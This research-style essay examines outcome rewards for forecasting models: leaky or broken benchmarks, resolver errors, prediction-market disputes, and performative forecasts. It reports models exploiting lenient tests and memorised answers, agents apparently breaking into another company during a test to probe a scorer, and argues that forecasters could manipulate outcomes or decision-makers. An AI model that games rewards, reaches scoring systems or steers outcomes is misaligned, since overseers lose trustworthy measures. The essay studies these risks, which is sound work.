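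Unfair tests also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In training, if every attempt at an unfair task fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. If one attempt happens to use the expected name, training reinforces the guess or the memory that produced it.

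OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Lenient tests are more worrying for training because a model can learn to exploit them, whereas a test that rejects good work often just wastes the task.

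OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now favours private tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. These tasks are less likely to end up in training data. However, they cost more, and the first audit shows that three careful reviewers can still miss a lot.

### Questions written with hindsight

Developers usually train forecasters on events that are already over, and knowing how things turned out can affect which questions they ask. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the visitor couldn't yet know that it was no. Similarly, if researchers in 2025 score a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she wouldn't have turned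 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

Questions that a model writes from old news articles can give away the answer in a different way, because some would never have been asked unless the event had happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave it no news. It answered more than 80% of later yes-or-no questions correctly, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions from Metaculus, it scored only 55%.

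Paleka and colleagues focus mainly on testing forecasters, but training on such questions would reward a model for learning that oddly specific events happen. The model would then be badly overconfident when people ask about specific events in advance.

As a remedy, some researchers add a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer, although Paleka and colleagues found that the questions remained too specific. A stricter rule is to keep a question only if researchers could already have verified every possible answer, but this leaves fewer questions. Two methods described earlier also guard against hindsight. Turtel and colleagues had their questions written only from articles published before the cutoff date, and *FutureWorld* uses questions about the next day.

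### Answers that leak

Even a fair question teaches little about forecasting if the model can find or remember the answer. Removing articles published after the cutoff only partly prevents this. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked near the top. The pages may be old, but the search engine ranks them using later information. A search engine that only matches words would avoid this but find worse evidence.

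A model can also remember an outcome from its original training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how much even a partial memory can help. They assume that the memory moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which gives

Brier score with leakage = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

If an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement a full leak would give. The gain is largest for events that surprised people, because honest forecasts of those events have the most error.

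Researchers often test for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that settled after the models' training data ended, so none could have remembered the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about the period close to the end of their data, which produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of extra scoring can distinguish this knowledge from a leak without outside information.

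Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to tell leakage from legitimate knowledge. The first is to look for a sudden rise in error exactly where the training data ends. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden rise is evidence of leakage, though only for events near that date. The second is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data ends before the events in question, which works only if both models' knowledge fades at the same rate. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual test, but they could have missed small leaks.

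Training can also leak answers. A model that has just learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries before it. Developers can prevent this by sorting the questions by date, but then the model always knows what happened just before each question, so it practises only short-term forecasts.

### What happens to doubtful cases

Turtel and colleagues discarded every question their resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. This removes wrong labels, but it can change the frequencies the model learns. Suppose 100 similar events each have a 60% chance of happening, and 60 of them do. News reports confirm all 60. Of the 40 that don't happen, half leave no clear record, so the developers discard those questions. Of the 80 questions left, 60 resolved yes, so the model scores best by forecasting 75%.

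Paying people to settle a random sample of the discarded questions would reveal a bias like this. The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on each one, even with AI help.

Discarding doubtful cases also removes ones like Cardi B's appearance and the Iran memorandum, so training doesn't teach the model how often a seemingly simple claim ends in a dispute over wording. Keeping doubtful cases and guessing their answers will mislabel some of them. If developers record 5% of answers wrongly at random, an event that is certain to happen gets the label "yes" only 95% of the time, and the model scores best by never giving a probability above 95%.

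### When the model chooses what to claim

In the cases discussed so far, someone else writes the question. In ordinary use a model decides what to assert, and it can raise its reward by asserting things that are easy to get right. Damani and colleagues used a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. If the model states its confidence honestly, a claim that is 99% likely to be true earns about 0.98 on average under this reward, and a claim that is 70% likely earns 0.49. The model would therefore do better to predict that the central bank will still exist next month than to predict what the bank will do with interest rates.

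A vague claim such as "tensions in the region will continue" is safe in another way, because almost nothing could prove it false and a generous resolver would mark it as true. Dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's tests similarly made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later.

For claims that a model volunteers, developers could reward improvement on a baseline. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how far a forecaster beats the human crowd. If the crowd gives a claim 99% and it proves true, the model can gain at most 0.01², or 0.0001, so safe claims add almost no reward. If the crowd gives it 60%, the model can gain up to 0.4², or 0.16. But most claims have no crowd forecast, and a model could search for claims where the baseline happens to be poor.

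Developers could also reward only claims that have a clear meaning, a date and a way to check them. A person or model would have to apply that test to every claim. Bosse and colleagues used a language model, which passed only questions it rated "great" for clarity. If developers used such a filter in training, part of the reward would again depend on a judge's opinion, and a model could learn to write claims that merely look precise. The study of truth-seeking described earlier also did not find a promising way to measure vagueness directly.

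## Who reads the criteria and declares the outcome

Even when a claim is carefully worded, a resolver has to decide whether events met its criteria. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, President Trump told reporters he had spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, about the conflict. Polymarket was running a contract worth about $12 million on whether the two would talk that month. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. Polymarket announced that credible reports did not agree that the two had talked, and the contract settled as No (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

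Cases like this support a regress objection to outcome rewards. Developers reward outcomes to avoid rewarding a judge's opinion, but the resolver's verdict is also an opinion. If they appoint someone to check the resolver, that person may need to be checked too.

Supporters can reply that the resolver has an easier job than the judge. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compares the job to fact-checking, because the resolver only has to find out whether something happened, not estimate whether it will. The resolver also doesn't need to see the model's argument, and in *Future-as-Label* it didn't. Turtel and colleagues expected its mistakes there to add only noise, but in practice a resolver's mistakes often follow a pattern that a model can learn.

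### Five kinds of resolver

| Resolver | Suitable questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program reading a data feed | Prices and sports scores | Can't interpret a claim |
| Official record | Published statistics, election results | May be late, missing or a poor fit for the question |
| Fixed language model | Most questions, at low cost | Repeats its mistakes |
| Platform staff | Most questions | Takes staff time, and everyone has to trust one company |
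| Vote | Most questions | Voters may follow each other or have money at stake |

A program leaves the least room for opinion, because the same figures always produce the same result. Polymarket uses one to settle contracts on whether a price, such as bitcoin's, will go up or down over a set period. The program takes an average price at the start and another at the end, both from the data service Chainlink. If the second average is equal to or higher than the first, the contract settles as Up.

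Official records cover more questions, but they don't always fit the form of the claim. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out that Polymarket's format allowed only one outcome to count as true.

Kalshi's staff check results against sources named in advance, and a committee handles the ambiguous cases. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to settle markets and credits this arrangement with correcting honest errors and preventing manipulation. But the comparison assumes that people can trust the company, and the arrangement also requires staff to deal with every contract.

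### How accurate language models are

A developer who needs thousands of verdicts will probably use a language model. Bosse and colleagues had models settle the 1,499 questions their automated system had written. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave a verdict on each one. They disagreed on 131, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided those.

The expert who checked 100 of these questions by hand found four mistakes. The system had answered two questions incorrectly and had answered two others that it should have cancelled. The researchers assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which gave them an estimate of 4.9%, or (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2). With so few questions checked, the true rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

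Kota's resolvers, three models including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, were less accurate. They settled 1,189 questions from Kalshi. For each question, all three read the same search results, at most ten, none published more than a day after the resolution date. Each model agreed with Kalshi's verdict on 81% or 82% of questions, whereas always answering No would have scored 59%. Combining their votes, with more weight for confident answers, raised agreement to 83.4%.

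A majority vote of three models that made independent mistakes would have been right about 91% of the time. But the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, so adding more models of this kind would probably not help much.

The gap is hard to interpret because the two studies used different models and questions. Bosse and colleagues' agents could run their own searches, and their questions had already passed a check that a program could settle them. Developers who use unfiltered questions should probably expect less than 95% accuracy. Kota's results also varied widely by subject: 92.9% in sports, 91.3% in elections, 79.4% in politics, 66.1% in cryptocurrency and 58.0% for questions about companies.

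Both comparisons need a correct answer, which often comes from another resolver. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had language models settle 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. The best model matched the voters' final result in 89.6% of cases, but if the voters were wrong, a model that gave the right answer counted as mistaken. The researchers also relied on instructing the models to use only information from before each vote, so a model's search may sometimes have turned up the result.

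Kota also tested whether resolvers should discuss a question before resolving it. Each model received the others' anonymized reasoning and verdicts and could then change its own verdict. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. The separate votes were right and the discussion wrong on 117 questions, while the reverse happened on only 37. Kota's explanation is that models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models gave confidently. Accuracy rose from 58% to 68% on questions about companies, but there were only 50 of them.

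Unlike the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, this one used models that nobody had trained to expose each other's errors. It still suggests that seeing later evidence doesn't protect a resolver from a persuasive argument, so developers have good reason to keep the forecaster's reasoning away from the resolver.

### What wrong verdicts teach a forecaster

Suppose a resolver gets a share e of its verdicts wrong at random. If an event has probability p, the chance that the resolver declares it true is

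p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 5% of verdicts are wrong and the event has a 99% chance of happening, the chance of a verdict that it happened is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.941. A model that estimates the event's chance at 99% therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 94.1%. Under the log score, where higher is better, it would average −0.22 by reporting 94.1% and −0.28 by reporting 99%.

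Random errors distort moderate forecasts less than extreme ones. A model that believes an event is 60% likely scores best by forecasting 59%. More likely events still get higher forecasts, and a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original belief. With a 5% error rate, a forecast of 94.1% corresponds to a belief of (0.941 − 0.05) ÷ 0.9 = 0.99, or 99%.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. Suppose a resolver is always right about events that make the news but misses half of the obscure events that happen, because it finds no reports of them. If a quarter of the questions concern obscure events and every event has a 40% chance of happening, the resolver is wrong on 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%, of all questions.

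Random errors at the same rate would move a 40% forecast only to 41%. With this resolver, the model does best by forecasting 40% for events that would make the news and 20% for obscure ones, so it learns to predict what the resolver will find. Its developer could correct the forecasts only by working out which kinds of events the resolver tends to miss.

Bosse and colleagues found mistakes of this type. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list within eleven weeks. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no reports of an obscure decision and concluded that nobody had made it. The agents also tended to believe the short summaries in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Most agents of this kind have trouble with databases that require filling in a form and can't reliably extract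 figures from long documents.

A better model avoids some of these mistakes. One question depended on whether a government website had listed certain road-safety grants between two dates. Gemini 3 Pro gave a verdict based on the current page, which had a "last updated" date within the period. Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either found archived copies of the page from the right dates or concluded that it couldn't verify the answer.

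A model trained on outcomes can learn what a resolver tends to miss, much as a model trained on approval can learn what a judge tends to miss. But if the developers choose the questions and the resolver never sees the model's answers, the model can exploit this only by changing the probabilities it gives.

### How token holders settle a dispute

When people disagree about a Polymarket result, the decision can go to holders of a digital token called UMA. The system that runs these votes, also called UMA, assumes that a proposed result is correct unless someone challenges it. Polymarket and UMA describe the process as follows:

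1. A proposer states the result and puts up a bond, usually $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the result within two hours by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the result is final and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. If someone does, a second proposal follows. The dispute goes to a vote only if someone challenges that one too.
4. People argue about the evidence on the chat service Discord for a day or two. Token holders then have 24 hours to vote in secret and another 24 to reveal their votes.
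5. A result wins when holders of at least 65% of the staked tokens support it. Staked tokens are those that holders have deposited in order to vote, and each one counts as a vote.

Holders who vote for the losing result, or don't vote, lose some of their stake to those who voted for the winning one. In UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the voting system released in 2023, the loss is 0.1% of the holder's stake for each vote. A holder with 100,000 tokens, worth about $51,000 in May 2026, would lose 100 tokens, or about $51. If a false result won, the same person would receive $10,000 from 10,000 Polymarket shares that paid $1 each on that result.

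The reward depends on how other voters vote, not on what happened. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how prediction markets work, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which face others will choose. Voters usually expect each other to choose the truth, because it is the most obvious answer to agree on. But a voter who thinks Yes is correct and expects No to win can expect to lose part of their stake by voting Yes.

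UMA keeps votes secret so that voters can't copy one another or coordinate on a false result, but they can still announce how they plan to vote. Before the vote on Trump and Xi, someone with about 10% of the voting power said on Discord that they would vote Yes. Polymarket's odds of a Yes rose as high as 96.5%, without any new reports of a conversation. After Polymarket announced its own view, dozens of voters switched sides, and No won. These voters knew more than anyone could have known before March, but they also heard arguments and announcements from people who wanted a particular result.

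Voters may also have to decide what a word means. In one market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit and others didn't. Voters chose No, but neither later news nor more careful research could have shown that this was the only reasonable reading.

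### Voters who have placed bets

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of who votes in these disputes. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money at stake in the result. The ten largest wallets, or token accounts, held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

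*Barron's*, which published Devor's article, randomly sampled 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and all of these voters supported the result that would pay them. The *Journal* found such bets in a much smaller share of disputes, perhaps because the two analyses covered different periods or counted bets differently.

Someone who believes a claim is true has a reason both to buy Yes shares and to vote Yes, so a vote that matches the voter's bet isn't proof of dishonesty. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the votes *Barron's* had identified hadn't changed any results. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom a UMA group removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on contracts they had bet on. Scout argued that the only alternative was voters who had no conflict of interest but were "morons".

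The clearest failure involved a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US before April 2025. Traders had exchanged about $7 million in it. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed Yes, and the contract settled as Yes even though others challenged the proposal. According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, a single wallet cast about 25% of the votes. Yes needed 65%, so other voters must have supported it too. One possible reason, according to *SoK*, is that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has openly backed a false result.

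Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and gave no refunds. In August 2025, UMA limited proposals to 37 approved addresses but didn't change who could vote.

Liu and colleagues explain how someone could profit from such a vote. Once the true result is clear, shares in the false one become almost worthless. An attacker could buy a million of them at one cent each, for $10,000, and receive $1 million if the vote declared the false result. UMA's defence is that a corrupt vote would make its token lose value, and attackers would share the loss because voters have to wait a week to withdraw their stake. But Liu and colleagues point out that the size of this loss isn't tied to the profit from a particular contract. The loss also does nothing for the traders cheated by the false result. In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, and a lower token price makes it cheaper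 to buy control of a vote.

### Results that nobody challenges

Polymarket told *Barron's* that only 0.21% of its contracts had gone to a vote over the previous twelve months. Studies have used Polymarket results to train models, and if the 1,028 events in Ye and colleagues' training data were typical, only about two would have gone to a vote. In a large training set with the same rate of votes, even if every vote went the wrong way, a model with 99% confidence in an outcome would do best to report 98.8%, provided the errors followed no pattern.

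Heavily traded political contracts may be disputed more often than contracts on routine sports results, so a training set built from them could contain more doubtful verdicts. Developers also can't easily identify and remove the contracts that will be disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang asked language models to predict disputes from a contract's rules, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think disputes depend more on how events unfold and how the media report them than on the contract's wording.

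An unchallenged result can also be wrong. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes an incorrectly settled contract on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers. The system relies on someone being available to challenge a false proposal within the two hours, after which nobody can reverse the result. In Liu and colleagues' data, more than half of challenges occurred because someone had proposed a result too early, not because the question was difficult.

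Liu and colleagues would keep the vote for routine disputes but let anyone who put up a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer found the vote was wrong, the voters responsible would forfeit their stake to the people they had harmed. The researchers used past disputes to simulate how much voters would need to be paid to take part. In their main scenario, the payment was at most about $120 for 99% of the contracts the scheme accepted.

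Appeals make manipulation less profitable, but people who use the verdicts still have to trust the final reviewer, who also has to interpret the criteria and whose decision nobody checks. Courts have the same structure, with most cases ending at a lower level and a few going to a higher court whose decision is final.

### Tampering with the evidence

A resolver that relies on later evidence can be wrong if someone has altered that evidence. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground outside Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, reported it. Traders had put about $14 million into a Polymarket contract on Iranian strikes. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes how bettors threatened to kill him if he didn't rewrite the story. According to Fox News, they wanted him to say that what landed was a fragment of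 an interceptor, a missile fired to stop another one.

At least one of them offered him a share of the winnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Fabian considered changing his report but stood by it and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved.

If he had given in, an honest resolver could have read the altered report and declared the wrong result. Hiding the forecasts from the resolver would not have prevented this. Criteria that require several independent sources would make such pressure less effective, but only if the resolver checks that the sources are independent. A language model that relies on the summaries in search results might treat ten copies of one altered report as ten confirmations.

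An AI system may also investigate the scoring process itself. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Developers who reward outcomes therefore have to keep the model's arguments away from the resolver and also prevent the model from reaching the scoring program and the records that program uses.

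## When the forecast can change the outcome

A model can raise an outcome reward by changing the outcome, just as it can raise a judge-belief reward by changing the judge's mind. Careful resolvers and independent sources don't prevent it from influencing the outcome, because they would correctly report an event that the model had helped to bring about.

If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the announcement. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the thing it forecasts. The proof that honest probabilities score best doesn't cover such forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect events, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

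### The pull towards predictable events

Even a forecaster who honestly reports an event's probability p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. A forecaster who can influence the event can reduce this loss by pushing its probability away from 50%. The expected loss is the same at 10% and at 90%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the outcome that people want.

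Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a probability r that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns they expect to succeed, so publishing r makes the real probability 0.4 + 0.4r.

| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
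| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

Only a forecast of 66.7% remains accurate after people have read it. The forecaster still gets the best score by announcing that success is certain, although one campaign in five will then fail. Raising the forecast from 66.7% to 67.7% adds only 0.00004 to the loss through inaccuracy, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the loss by about 0.00135.

The log score penalizes a wrong forecast of 100% without limit, so a forecaster should never announce 100%, but there is still an incentive to exaggerate. The best announcement is about 82%, which makes the real probability about 73%.

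Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem is general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, as 66.7% does here. They prove that for every scoring rule that makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts can't affect outcomes, there are situations in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and takes a random form, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

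A forecaster with little influence over the outcome has little reason to exaggerate. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, if each extra point in the forecast adds at most s points to the real probability, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most s/2. In the crowdfunding example, s is 0.4 and the error reaches the limit of 20 points. If the real probability were 0.6 + 0.1r instead, where r is the forecast, the fixed point would still be 66.7%, but the best-scoring forecast would be 68.8% and the real probability 66.9%, an error of about 1.9 points.

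Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

Better scoring rules offer only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the forecast's error as small as developers like, provided they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules must penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. They give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast poorly where the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error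 arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but the result applies only within that model.

### When an honest forecast does harm

Even a fixed point can be a bad thing to announce. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for the readers' response gives three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds the best-scoring low forecast and the best-scoring forecast overall:

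| Forecast of a run | Real probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are equally honest and get the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain gets the best score.

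Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, warn that a very capable model might steer the world to make it easier to predict. If people trade on its forecasts, it could predict a fall in share prices, prompt people to sell, and so cause the fall. Shareholders wouldn't necessarily prevent this by recognizing the danger, because each one who believed the forecast would still do better to sell. Highly predictable worlds aren't generally good ones. For example, people would be easier to predict if they were dead. People could refuse to act on forecasts of terrible futures, but the model would then have an incentive to find predictable futures that only looked good.

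This is an argument about what a future model might do, not an observation. The model would have to choose its forecasts based on their effects. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) identifies several ways this could arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or a habit learned from historical data might have new effects once people start to rely on the model. Competition between companies could also select for it. In the crowdfunding example, a company that always announced 100% would have a better record than an honest one, 0.200 against 0.222, and customers who compared only those records would choose the company that exaggerated.

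### Training on outcomes that are already fixed

The simplest precaution is to train a model only on events that finished before it made its forecast, as in *Future-as-Label*. Like the consequence-invariant training of Bengio and colleagues, this gives the model no reward for influencing events, provided developers don't choose between versions of the model by their results on live forecasts.

Training on historical data removes the direct incentive to influence outcomes through forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that these data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the result. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the model for taking its influence into account, so developers can't tell from this training alone how the model will behave once the public reads its forecasts.

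Training on live events can also avoid the incentive if each update treats the result as given. Suppose developers first announce a forecast of 0% for many campaigns like the one in the example, and 40% of them succeed. They retrain the model to forecast 40%, and 56% of the next group succeed. The following forecasts are 56%, 62.4% and 65%, approaching 66.7%. Each update moves the forecast towards the observed success rate without rewarding the model for having influenced that rate. Scoring several forecasts of one event against the same result should work similarly, because the published forecast's influence on the result is the same for all of them.

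Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, but the updates don't ensure the fixed point is a good one. In the bank example, retraining leads to a forecast of 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any above it, so whether the bank survives could depend on the model's first forecast.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model forecasts 90%, they receive the care and only 20% die. If developers then retrain it to forecast 20%, the patients lose the care and 90% die, so repeated retraining would keep switching the forecast between 90% and 20%. A model that chose the best-scoring forecast would forecast exactly 70%. The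 patients would then not get the extra care, and the expected Brier score would be 0.13, whereas any forecast that triggered the care would score worse than 0.41.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Another remedy is to score a forecast only when it had no chance to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version a counterfactual oracle. An oracle in this sense is an AI system that can only answer questions. It works as follows:

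1. Someone asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer from everyone, which happens only rarely.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the result and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people then read the answer.

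The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

This suits warnings. In the hospital example, the oracle would forecast a 90% risk of death, which is what doctors need to know before they decide on extra care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, or forecasts that don't come true because someone acted on them. But the hospital would occasionally have to leave a forecast unread to train the oracle, and some patients might then miss care they needed.

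The oracle also learns slowly under this method. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, people must ask about a hundred questions to get one scored result. Some questions require an experiment too. For example, an oracle asked whether a treatment works can learn only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The automatic scoring system must be safe from tampering. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an answer has been hidden, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.

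A forecast may no longer be accurate once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast therefore earned 7.8 when the network forecast 6. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

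Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding one model's answer would be enough if there were many powerful models. Other models might predict the hidden answer and act on it, or people might read similar forecasts elsewhere. They think developers would probably have to ask for forecasts about a world with no powerful AI systems, which would be less useful for making decisions in a world that had them.

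### Making forecasters compete

A decision-maker could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action. The hospital would ask how likely a patient is to die with extra care and without it. The forecasts would no longer need to account for the hospital's response, but the model could still manipulate the choice. If it honestly forecast a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the hospital would provide the care, and the model's expected Brier score would be 0.16. If it falsely forecast a 95% risk with care, the hospital would withhold the care. The model would then be scored on its honest 90% forecast, for a better expected score of 0.09, and the false forecast could not be checked because the patient never received the care.

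Hudson's solution is to ask at least two models and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If two models both tell the lie about extra care, their scores are equal and each ends up with zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 20%, and the hospital follows the most favourable forecast it receives, the patient gets the care. The honest model then has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.72, so the honest model leads by 0.56. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome no longer helps a model, because it improves an honest rival's score by the same amount.

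Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for other actions can be somewhat inaccurate. In experiments in a toy environment, models trained with this score did not learn to manipulate. Models that had already learned to manipulate unlearned it faster and more fully with this score than when Hudson only removed the incentive to manipulate.

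The theorem makes the demanding assumption that every model knows the true probabilities. If two copies of a model share the mistaken belief that extra care is useless, neither can gain by correcting the other, and the patient doesn't get that care. The proof also assumes that the models influence the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice. A model that could act in the world might still gain by making its own forecast come true instead of its rival's.

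### Which forecasters have enough influence

The objection is weak for a model trained offline on settled events, and the remaining concern depends on how the model generalizes. Many live questions are also fairly safe. No forecast will change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, and a forecast that nobody acts on can't make itself come true.

The risk is greater when many people trust a public forecast and can affect the result, as with bank runs, share prices or fundraising. Developers need at least to know whether training gives the model credit for people's reactions to its forecasts. They should also check whether the forecasts stay accurate once published, which a good average score doesn't show.

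Agents that can trade, send messages or change websites are a more serious case, because they could make their forecasts come true even if nobody believes them. They could also tamper with the sources the resolver uses. MONA, which gives an action no credit for later rewards, would weaken the incentive to do either.

### Traders who moved the price of bitcoin

People who bet on Polymarket already have a similar incentive, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some have acted on it. The paper studies contracts on whether bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Until August 2026, these contracts settled on one price reading at the start of the period and one at the end. A trader who had bet on a rise could therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the final reading.

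After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even. In those close cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. A price moved by real news would probably have stayed where it was.

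Dai and colleagues labelled the tenth of periods with the largest relative trading imbalance at the end as manipulated. When the late trading went against an outcome that Polymarket traders had priced at 90% or more, that outcome lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The 34% figure is based on only 304 periods among about 16,000, so roughly 100 apparently safe bets failed. A large order placed for some other reason could also change the result, so the figure alone doesn't prove intent to manipulate.

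The researchers linked 821 accounts to $8.2 million of profit in the manipulated periods over about two months. This is weaker evidence, because they identified the manipulators by their profits in those same periods. The accounts roughly broke even in the other periods, but so would traders who had just been lucky in the manipulated ones. Polymarket bets are public, but Binance doesn't reveal who placed the late orders, so the researchers couldn't directly match the bets to the orders.

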